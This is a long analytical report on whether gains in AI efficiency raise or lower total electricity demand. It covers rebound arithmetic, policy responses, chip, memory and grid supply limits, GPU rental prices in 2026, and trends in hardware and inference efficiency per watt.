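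Electricity is a small share of AI's costs, which weakens the case that efficiency raises total power demand. According to the 2007 assessment, direct rebound should be smaller where energy is a minor expense, as with electronic appliances.

The effect of efficiency on total power demand also depends heavily on which uses of AI are too expensive today. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts a month worth checking with AI at up to $5 each, and 100,000 customer messages worth sorting at up to 10 cents each. All the tasks are the same size. The price per task starts at $1, and both the price and the energy needed per task halve four times.

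| Price of a task | Tasks per month | Energy use, starting level = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 cents | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 25 cents | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 12.5 cents | 1,000 | 0.125 |
| 6.25 cents | 101,000 | 6.3 |

Someone who studied this company during the first three halvings would find no rebound. The fourth halving makes it worth sorting the messages, and energy use jumps to more than six times its starting level. If the company has no further uses for AI, every later halving saves energy again. Jevons's steam plough follows the same pattern. A low or high rebound in one year is therefore weak evidence about the next.

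### Growth that would have happened anyway

People also use more AI for reasons other than its price, such as their employers buying it for them, and that growth is not rebound. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that researchers struggle to separate the growth AI causes from growth that would have happened anyway, because AI is now part of so many products and companies disclose so little about where they use it. They also concede that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and people's behaviour affect one another.

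Critics of AI often contrast a fall in energy per request with a rise in a company's total emissions. Masley quotes an article that does this with Google. The electricity used for a typical Gemini text prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, while one measure of the company's emissions rose by 11 percent in a year. Both numbers can be right without the first having caused the second, because Google's emissions also reflect its search engine, video site and cloud business.

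Growth can also lead companies to improve efficiency. Another writer whom Masley quotes argues that a low figure per prompt should worry people, because a company reaches it only by building more and denser data centres. Masley notes that this reverses the Jevons paradox. A company that answers billions of requests has good reason to invest in making each one cheaper. Efficiency and electricity use would then rise together even if lower prices didn't affect demand.

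### Is the extra use bad?

Masley doesn't deny that efficiency may raise AI's energy use, but argues that this harms the climate only if AI adds more emissions than it prevents. Solar panels became cheaper to make, partly because each one took less energy, and manufacturers now use far more energy in total to produce them. Few environmentalists regret this, because a panel prevents many times the emissions its production causes.

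For AI, Masley relies mainly on the IEA, which estimated in 2025 that existing AI applications, if widely adopted, could cut energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by about 5 percent in 2035. The IEA also expects emissions from all data centres to peak at about 320 million tonnes in 2030. That would be roughly 1.3 percent of the world's emissions that year if countries follow an ambitious path to net zero. AI and the internet would then have to prevent only a little over 1 percent of emissions elsewhere to offset those from their data centres.

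Gillingham and colleagues make the same point more broadly. People who run a more efficient air conditioner for longer do so because they enjoy the cool air, so the rebound makes society worse off only if the harm to others, such as pollution, exceeds this benefit.

The comparison with solar panels is imperfect because every panel produces clean electricity, whereas an AI model may plan a shorter delivery route or help an oil company find more oil. Most of the climate benefits Masley lists come from specialised systems that manage power grids or buildings, while the growth in electricity use comes largely from general language models. Luccioni and colleagues consider the claims of a net benefit largely hypothetical, and Masley concedes that self-driving cars could make travel so cheap that emissions rise. Even if AI proves good for the climate, utilities will still need extra power to supply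 new data centres.

### What follows for policy

If efficiency doesn't reduce total electricity use, governments that want to reduce it need other tools. The usual first demand is disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues want companies to reveal which models they deploy, in which industries and for what purposes, which researchers need to know to measure rebound. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, want independent checks to replace companies' own reporting. They would also require an environmental assessment before a company releases a model, deploys it widely or greatly expands its infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* draws on Luccioni and colleagues to argue for laws, because voluntary reporting misses much of AI's impact.

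Economists' standard remedy is to use prices. Sorrell suggests that a carbon or energy tax could rise as efficiency improves, keeping the cost of using energy about the same so that people have no reason to use more.

An electricity tax that cancels the savings from efficiency would work for some AI improvements and hardly at all for others. Suppose a job costs $100 to run, including $7 for electricity, which is close to the share in Epoch AI's model of a data centre. If engineers halve only the electricity use, a $3.50 tax restores the old cost. If a better algorithm halves everything, the job costs $50, including $3.50 for electricity. Restoring the old cost would then take a $50 tax, which would make electricity about 15 times as expensive.

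No government is likely to impose such a tax, which is perhaps the best argument for limiting total use directly. Luccioni and colleagues mention proposals to restrict the scale of AI, but say that these remain on the fringes of the field. They also suggest that governments could set a fixed energy budget and favour uses such as sustainable development over personalised advertising. Officials would then have to decide which uses of AI deserve electricity, whereas under a tax users would make that decision themselves.

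Under the European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive, data centre operators report their PUE and their water usage effectiveness (WUE), the water a site uses per unit of electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) object in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* that both are ratios and can improve while a site's total consumption grows.

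Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to the power used by its computing equipment, does not measure how much electricity the site uses. In a European Commission study, the average PUE was 1.36 overall and 1.21 at sites above 10 megawatts. If an operator replaced a site that had 5 megawatts of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.36 with one that had 50 megawatts and a PUE of 1.21, the PUE would improve by 11 percent, while the power drawn would rise from 6.8 to 60.5 megawatts.

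Onitiu and colleagues go further and argue that the rules encourage expansion. They say small technical improvements soon stop lowering the scores, so operators have to refit their sites for larger AI workloads to keep reporting progress. The evidence for this is weaker. They illustrate it with an imagined facility and don't show that any operator has expanded to improve its PUE, and demand for AI is a far more obvious reason to build.

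They propose that operators disclose the trade-offs behind improved scores and compare those scores with a baseline that shows whether the environment has benefited. Regulators would also track whether growing demand has cancelled the gains. These changes would make it much harder to present a growing site as saving energy, though they would not limit its electricity use.

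## The case that chips, sites and money set power demand

Efficiency changes AI's total electricity use only if it changes how many chips companies run, or how hard they run them. While computing is scarce, it may do neither. Companies install every accelerator they can get and keep it busy, so that

Power = installed chips × watts per chip × utilisation

Watts per chip is the maximum power a chip can draw, including its share of the server, cooling and other overhead. Utilisation is the average share of that maximum it draws. The number of tasks is not part of the calculation. A better algorithm lets the same chips write more answers at the same power. Chip factories, grid connections and investors then determine how much electricity AI uses, and efficiency determines how much work it does with that electricity.

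Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, came close to this view in a 2025 joint forecast. They expected developers to keep scaling up their models regardless of efficiency breakthroughs, and US AI power capacity to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*.

### Rationing instead of rebound

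If efficiency doubles and power demand stays the same, the rebound is by definition 100 percent. In the usual kind of rebound, a lower price attracts more use. But when chips are scarce, providers are already turning work away at the current price, so use can double without a price change.

AI companies rationed their services in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's server capacity was lagging behind demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. The limits alone are weak evidence of scarcity. As Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains, a subscriber on a flat $20 plan who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much and pays nothing extra. Providers would have to cap such users even if chips were plentiful, but flat pricing doesn't explain the outages as easily.

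Chips would keep running even if they were much less scarce, because electricity costs so little compared with the rent a chip brings in. Nvidia's B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, or about 3.4 kilowatts with the overhead in Epoch AI's breakdown of an AI data centre. At the electricity price in Epoch AI's cost model, that power costs about 28 cents an hour. B300s rented for $10.87 an hour in late November 2026. An owner who has already paid for the chip has little reason to switch it off unless the rent falls by more than 90%.

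### Capacity and the laboratories' budgets

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The estimate multiplies sales of each chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other infrastructure. This is an upper limit, because AI would draw that much only if every chip ran at full power at once.

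Actual consumption was well below that. Thirty gigawatts running all year would use about 263 TWh, but the IEA puts the 2025 consumption of AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh, an average of about 18 GW. Much of the gap must come from growth during the year, because 30 GW is the year-end figure. Some chips had also not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, with a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, about a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. The rest of the gap probably reflects chips that draw less than their rated power.

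Operators have used better hardware to fit more computing into ever larger sites. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, power grows about 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, which implies that computing per watt rose by a little over 40 percent a year. The supply view predicts this pattern, but backfire would produce it too.

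Spending by the AI laboratories has grown even faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly raised its spending on computing from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, as newer chips did more computation per watt. OpenAI estimated internally that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

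These budgets are a weaker guide to total power than they seem. The five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow by outbidding other users for chips, which leaves total power about the same. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

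### What limits the supply

The tightest limit in early 2026 was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* reports that leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. It also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to start operating, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

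Analysts estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. This limits how fast power demand can grow, but still allows very fast growth. One year at that rate would nearly double the 30 GW of capacity that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, even before adding cooling.

Chip packaging, which encloses the finished silicon and provides its power and cooling connections, was another constraint in 2025. Buyers also wait two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Local opposition helped to block or delay 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

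Queues for grid connections are a poor measure of demand. By January 2026, large projects in Texas, mostly data centres, had requested more than 230 GW, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Developers will build only some of them. This is one reason the IEA bases its projections on server shipments.

### Is electricity the bottleneck?

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, an Epoch AI newsletter from December 2025, Ostrovsky argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford expensive electricity. It can also install its own gas turbines, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. If one site cannot get enough power, developers can train a model across several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

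The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it to meet a few hours of peak demand. If data centres partly shut down at those times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the US grid could supply another 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* calls electricity the primary bottleneck, but attributes this to a backlog of grid connections rather than a shortage of energy. That makes its argument closer to Epoch AI's than it first appears. The median wait to connect a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months.

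On-site power can avoid the queue, but it may not be quick to build at large scale. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, and doubts that this is necessarily faster when turbines are scarce. xAI's 140 MW is less than 1 percent of the 25 GW of servers that memory makers could support in a year. Epoch AI argues persuasively that the price of electricity won't stop companies that can pay for chips, but it is less clear that they can all get equipment and connections on time.

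How more efficient hardware affects power demand depends heavily on whether chips or sites are scarcer. Suppose factories can make a million accelerators, each needing 2 kilowatts with overhead, and engineers halve that power without changing the chip's speed. If chips are the limit, the million new accelerators need 1 GW instead of 2 GW. If operators can get plenty of chips but only 2 GW of grid connections, they install two million accelerators and still use 2 GW.

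Better software changes neither the number of chips nor their rated power, so the claim that efficiency leaves power demand unchanged is stronger for software than for chips. In practice, chipmakers have used much of their progress to make each chip faster, and power ratings have risen.

### Money follows expected revenue

The IEA estimates that AI data centres cost $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including their equipment. The largest technology companies used to pay for them mostly out of earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would mean more borrowing.

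Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disputes The Information's claim that capital, rather than computing, is the primary bottleneck. Its test case is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly that much in debt. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

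Lenders were more cautious than these totals suggest. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while investors who lent $4.5 billion without this promise, and who are repaid after the other lenders, get 8.5 percent. Money was available to a fast-growing laboratory with a strong supplier behind it, but a smaller company may find it much harder to borrow.

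The deals also show the main weakness of the supply view. Investors lent against revenue they expected Anthropic to earn, and efficiency affects that revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 systems by selling access to their models. Renting a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year at $3 per GPU-hour, or up to $50 billion when a customer needs a large amount soon. If better software doubles the number of answers each chip can produce, and customers want the extra answers at nearly the old price, each gigawatt earns more and investors will pay for more gigawatts. If customers already have all the answers they want, each gigawatt earns less and some projects lose their funding.

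Efficiency can still affect power demand, but with a delay. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build. A new memory factory takes about two years, and a gas turbine takes about five years to arrive. The electricity AI uses in 2026 therefore largely reflects what investors expected in 2024 and 2025.

### What chip rents show

Renting a GPU became easier for several years while AI's power use rose steeply. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the firm's composite rental price falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025. Growing scarcity should have made GPUs more expensive and harder to rent, so power demand can rise without computing becoming scarcer.

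The GPU rental market then tightened. SemiAnalysis lists GPUs available on demand, without a long contract, as sold out from February to April 2026, a sign that the market had almost no spare capacity. Its price range for longer contracts rose from $1.45–2.00 in November 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. That is consistent with the 40 percent rise it reports in one-year H100 contract prices from their low in October 2025. In July, Amazon's cloud business raised its prices for reserving its most powerful Nvidia GPUs by 20 percent, according to the newsletter ARPU.

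Reports from late 2026 seem to conflict on how quickly GPU rents rose. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, writes that rents at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, rose 48 percent over the past year. The Chinese financial commentary 资本记事 (2026), in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估*, reports that rents for Nvidia's B200 rose by the same percentage since late August alone. Tunguz cites the data firm Silicon Data on the older Hopper and Ampere chips, while the Chinese figure comes from Ornn, whose index uses actual transactions. The two figures may be separate measurements that happen to agree, or one of the writers may have the dates wrong.

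The same week, SpaceX, which now owns xAI and rents out many of its GPUs, was reported to have cut its rental prices for Blackwell GPUs by up to about 35%. The Chinese news account *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) combines Ornn's prices with a report on SpaceX that SemiAnalysis sent to clients. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026) adds SemiAnalysis's figure for November contracts.

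| Rental price | Data from | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Ornn | from late August 2026 | up 48 percent |
| B200 | Ornn | 8 November to late November | down 8.8 percent, to $9.07 |
| H200 | Ornn | 11 November to late November | down 16 percent, to $6.53 |
| B300 | Ornn | mid-October to late November | down 24 percent, to $10.87 |
| B300 and GB300 contracts | SemiAnalysis | November | down 10 percent |
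| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | SemiAnalysis | November | down 20 to 35 percent, to $10–12 |

Most of the conflict comes from mixing different dates and products. The B200's price fell 8.8 percent to $9.07, so its peak was about $9.95. If the 48 percent rise ended at that peak, the late-August price was about $6.70, and B200s still cost 35 percent more in late November than in August. If the rise already includes the November fall, they cost 48 percent more. In both cases, the fall reversed only part of the autumn's increase.

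SpaceX's cut was larger because its small customers had been paying $15 to $15.50 an hour, well above what it charged Anthropic and Google for large orders. The new price is close to both the bulk rate and Ornn's market price for a B300. SpaceX also began looking for tenants to rent about 50,000 H200s at about $5 an hour from early 2027, after Anthropic decided not to keep renting them.

SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall in contract prices to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of 2026, five-year contracts had tied up nearly all new chips, so there were few short rentals. Then more capacity came onto the market or was about to: over 600 MW from an Nvidia programme, 3 GW that SpaceX is building and about 300 MW affected by new US export rules. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, as saying that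 clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while large, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk benefits if customers expect high prices. But he also said that SpaceX itself urgently wanted to rent GB300s that were already running.

By late 2026, small clusters and older chips had therefore become less scarce. These price falls do not show that chips were idle, and even the lowest rents were many times the cost of electricity. Lower rents matter more for what companies build next, because they reduce the value of GPUs as collateral. 资本记事 reports that lenders to neoclouds had cut the share of a purchase they would finance in advance from 80 to 50 percent.

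### If efficiency doubled overnight

Suppose a software improvement halves the computing needed for every task, while the number of chips stays the same. Power use the next day then depends on how much work is waiting. The table assumes that an idle chip draws a fifth of its maximum power and that nobody has yet reacted to a lower price.

| Situation before the improvement | Chips busy | Power, as a share of the maximum |
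|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, with as much work waiting as running | stays at 100 percent | stays at 100 percent |
| Scarce chips, with half as much work waiting as running | falls from 100 to 75 percent | falls from 100 to 80 percent |
| Half the chips idle, with no work waiting | falls from 50 to 25 percent | falls from 60 to 40 percent |

Power stays the same only in the first row, where the backlog is large enough to fill all the freed capacity. The laboratories' own research makes such a backlog more likely. Musk wanted to rent those GB300s to answer requests to xAI's Grok, so that SpaceX could use all the computing it had not rented out at Colossus 2, its largest data centre, for training. A company in that position would probably use chips freed by more efficient inference to train models. In the last row the work halves but power falls by only a third, because idle chips still draw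 electricity. Ordinary rebound could then cancel some or all of that saving, as lower prices attract new users.

Over several years, the number of chips also changes. If companies keep building until the revenue from a new chip just covers its cost, capacity eventually follows the ordinary rebound arithmetic. When efficiency has halved the whole cost of a task, AI needs twice as much power as it otherwise would if the elasticity of demand is 2, but 29 percent less if it is 0.5. Most of that difference would come from companies adding or cancelling data centres, because the owners of existing chips would still earn more by running them than by switching them off.

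## How much more computing each watt buys

AI hardware does roughly 30 to 40 percent more arithmetic per watt each year. Computing capacity has grown much faster than that, so total power use has kept rising. But arithmetic per watt is a poor measure of inference efficiency, which depends heavily on how fast a system can move data. Benchmarks of whole systems show far larger efficiency gains.

### Where a chip's energy goes

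A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Switching one on charges it and the wire attached to it, and switching it off drains that charge again. The energy this takes is roughly

Energy per on-off cycle = capacitance × voltage²

where capacitance is the charge that the transistor and wire hold per volt.

Arithmetic and moving data both use energy in this way, but moving data uses more because it travels along longer wires, which have more capacitance. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip can take over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. The rest of the energy is lost to leakage, the current that trickles through transistors even when they are off, so an idle chip still uses power. The split depends on the job. Training and reading a long document keep the arithmetic units busy, while writing a reply one token at a time mostly involves moving data.

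Smaller transistors have less capacitance, so they take less energy to switch. Until the mid-2000s, voltage also fell as transistors shrank. Since then it has fallen much more slowly, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak too much current. Cutting both capacitance and voltage by 30 percent reduces the energy per cycle by 66 percent, while cutting capacitance alone by 30 percent reduces it by only 30 percent.

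Lower-precision number formats store each number in fewer bits, or binary digits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data to move. It also reduces the work of multiplication, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which takes 256 small steps for two 16-bit numbers and 64 for two 8-bit numbers. Using fewer bits increases rounding error, but AI models tolerate this better than most scientific software does.

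Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, save energy by doing a block of calculations with one instruction and reusing the numbers they fetch. Multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks takes 4,096 multiplications but only 512 input numbers, so each number is used 16 times.

High-bandwidth memory stacks layers of memory next to the processor and connects them to it with thousands of short wires. Sending data over short wires takes less energy, and having many of them lets more data through at once. Faster links between chips help because the largest models don't fit on one chip. The chips that share a model constantly exchange results, and while they wait for results they draw power without doing any work.

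### The trend in arithmetic per watt

The energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The IEA puts the yearly gain at roughly 30 to 40 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that whole supercomputers gained 34 percent a year, almost entirely from better chips. The power needs of the leading supercomputers still doubled every year.

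Newer chips show smaller efficiency gains when the number format stays the same. Nvidia's GB300, which pairs B300 GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs, does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100 from 2022, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). But the rated power per GPU doubled from 700 to 1,400 watts, so 8-bit arithmetic per watt rose by only 25 percent in about three years, compared with the roughly 170 percent that growth of 40 percent a year would have produced.

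The GB300 makes up for this by supporting an even shorter number format. According to Nvidia's specifications, it does three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, and the H100 has no comparable 4-bit mode. A model that works well with 4-bit numbers therefore gets about 3.75 times as many operations per watt on the GB300 as on the H100, with a factor of 3 coming from the format and 1.25 from everything else.

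Over a longer period, number formats matter less. Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying operations per second by bits per operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. On this measure, the GB300 scores roughly 200 times as high as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The P100's fastest arithmetic was 16-bit, so operations per second must have risen about 800-fold, with a factor of 4 coming from shorter numbers. Matrix units, which the P100 lacked, account for much of the rest, as do larger chips that draw more power.

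These comparisons suggest that gains in arithmetic per watt have slowed, apart from those due to changes in number format, but the evidence isn't strong because the result depends on which chips are compared. Nvidia's B200, an earlier chip from the same Blackwell generation as the B300, draws 1,000 watts and does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100. That is 60 percent more per watt in about two years, or 26 percent a year. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing a dollar bought was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over.

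Gains from switching to smaller number formats will be harder to repeat, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit. Chipmakers can still improve efficiency by specialising their chips. In 2024 Meta's MTIA chip did up to 50 percent more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the H100.

Nvidia sells its newest GPU, Rubin, in a 72-GPU system called Vera Rubin NVL72. Each Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026). Blackwell has 208 billion, so part of Rubin's speed comes from having more silicon. The newest Google chip in Epoch AI's sales data, which run to the end of 2025, is the TPU v7 (Ironwood).

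### Why arithmetic misjudges inference

Suppose a chip can do 5,000 trillion operations a second and read 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It runs a model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token, each stored in one byte. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 100 billion bytes, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time. Doubling the memory's speed would nearly double the speed of the reply, which would barely change if the arithmetic units were twice as fast.

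Operators use less energy per token by serving many users together. If a chip generates a token for each of 100 users at once, it reads the model's parameters only once, and the energy for that reading is spread over 100 tokens. But the chip must also store intermediate results for every user's conversation, and long conversations fill its memory. A chip with more memory can serve more users per reading, even if its arithmetic is no faster.

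This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. The text the model has to process gets longer with each step.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates, in GB300 equivalents, how much work each chip can do on a fixed set of inference tasks. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on AI agents' tasks. This is ten times the gain in 8-bit arithmetic. Since the GB300's rated power is twice the H100's, its capacity per watt is about 12.5 times as high.

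The index also shows how much the links between GPUs matter. Nvidia sells the same GPUs in servers with groups of eight and in groups of 72 with fast links between them, and each GPU in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times as much capacity. SemiAnalysis measured a bigger difference for the B200, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026). Running DeepSeek's R1, each GPU produced 941 tokens a second in a group of eight and 4,130 in a group of 72. The index's 1.9 is modelled for agents' tasks, while SemiAnalysis measured one model, so the two ratios needn't agree.

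Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory is a likely reason for the difference. The total memory bandwidth of the AI chips sold, which Epoch AI estimates by multiplying each chip's sales by its bandwidth, has grown about 4.1-fold a year.

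The index is a model, so its results depend on the tasks it assumes. The H100's disadvantage would be smaller on short chats, which need less memory. The index also rates hardware that could run inference, though companies use much of it for training, where arithmetic matters more.

### Agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures real systems instead. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 steps. The model reads about 27,000 tokens per request on average. The firm adds agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the largest number it can serve at an acceptable speed. In the least demanding of three tiers, three quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens a second, and 95 percent must get their first token within 10 seconds. The firm then divides the number of agents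 by the power the chips draw during the test.

In results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 is far ahead of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The first two rows below come from *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026), and the third follows from them.

| | H200 | GB300 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per GPU | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |
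| Agents per megawatt of GPU power | 2,600 | 61,400 | 24 |
| Implied power per GPU | about 540 watts | about 940 watts | 1.7 |

Nvidia advertises the result as the GB300 running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Part of that lead may exist because Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 itself. Artificial Analysis says the H200 may have more room to improve.

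Software can make a chip much faster without any new hardware. Wing VC, an investment firm, reports that AMD's MI355X chip went from 192 tokens a second to 3,660 on the same model between February and May 2026, a 19-fold gain, after three changes to a free inference program.

The megawatt in this test covers only the GPUs and their memory, not other processors, networks or cooling. In Epoch AI's breakdown of an AI site at full load, the rest of the site uses 1.44 watts for every watt the GPUs use. By that ratio, 61,400 agents per megawatt of GPU power would be about 25,000 per megawatt of site power.

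Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now uses the total tokens a system processes per second as its main result, plotted against the speed each request gets. The total includes input tokens whose stored results the system reuses. These take far less energy than new tokens, so a high number of tokens per megawatt partly reflects good caching.

### Why the claims vary so much

*NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, July 2026) reported that Rubin systems produced ten times as many tokens as the GB200 at the same power. A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) announced that Nvidia had measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, which is newer and better than the GB200.

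A system's efficiency depends on how fast it has to answer. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark in November 2026. When a Vera Rubin system handled 1,536 requests at once, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only about 32 a second, and some waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the same hardware produced only 804 in total, a 61-fold difference.

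A vendor can therefore get a very large ratio by choosing a speed that the new system reaches easily and the old one can barely reach. Nvidia's 30-fold figure is a maximum from the company's own test, so it is a poor guide to how much electricity a typical customer will save. Independent tests at fixed speeds, such as Artificial Analysis's, are more useful. SemiAnalysis has also begun replaying agents' coding sessions on more than 1,000 chips of many kinds, because its earlier tests used single requests of fixed length.

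Even with these reservations, useful work per watt has clearly grown much faster than arithmetic per watt. The calculation below suggests that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the power its chips need grew about 1.9-fold. If so, each watt could support about 2.5 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

### More power in each chip and rack

An Nvidia data centre GPU drew up to about 400 watts in 2020. A Blackwell GPU draws about 1,000 watts, and the B300 version draws more. Over the same period, the power drawn by a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, rose from about 13 to 130 kilowatts. The newer rack uses as much power as roughly 110 average households, by the conversion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

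Higher power per chip accounts for only a factor of 2.5 in the tenfold increase in rack power. The remaining factor of 4 comes mostly from fitting more equipment into each rack. Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in one rack because fast copper links work only over short distances. These links make inference more efficient, but the need to keep them short is one reason racks use so much power.

More powerful racks don't by themselves increase AI's electricity use. A hall with 13 megawatts for computing equipment can hold 1,000 of the old 13-kilowatt racks or 100 of the new 130-kilowatt ones, and its maximum power is the same. The new racks are harder to run because air cannot easily carry away 130 kilowatts of heat from one cabinet. Operators therefore need liquid cooling, and many older data centres cannot take the new racks without expensive work.

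Buyers also get more computing for their money, which strengthens the rebound effect. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per watt has grown more slowly, by 34 to 40 percent a year, so a dollar now buys chips that draw more power in total. At these rates, a company that spent the same amount on chips every year would add 6 to 11 percent more power capacity each year than the year before.

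### From computing growth to power growth

Li's figures for chip sales imply that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If computing per watt grew 1.4-fold, then

Growth in power = 2.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.9

Efficiency would have had to rise 2.6-fold that year, rather than 1.4-fold, to keep power flat. Growth in supply has slowed since 2023, when the computing power of new chips rose about sixfold, but it is still fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

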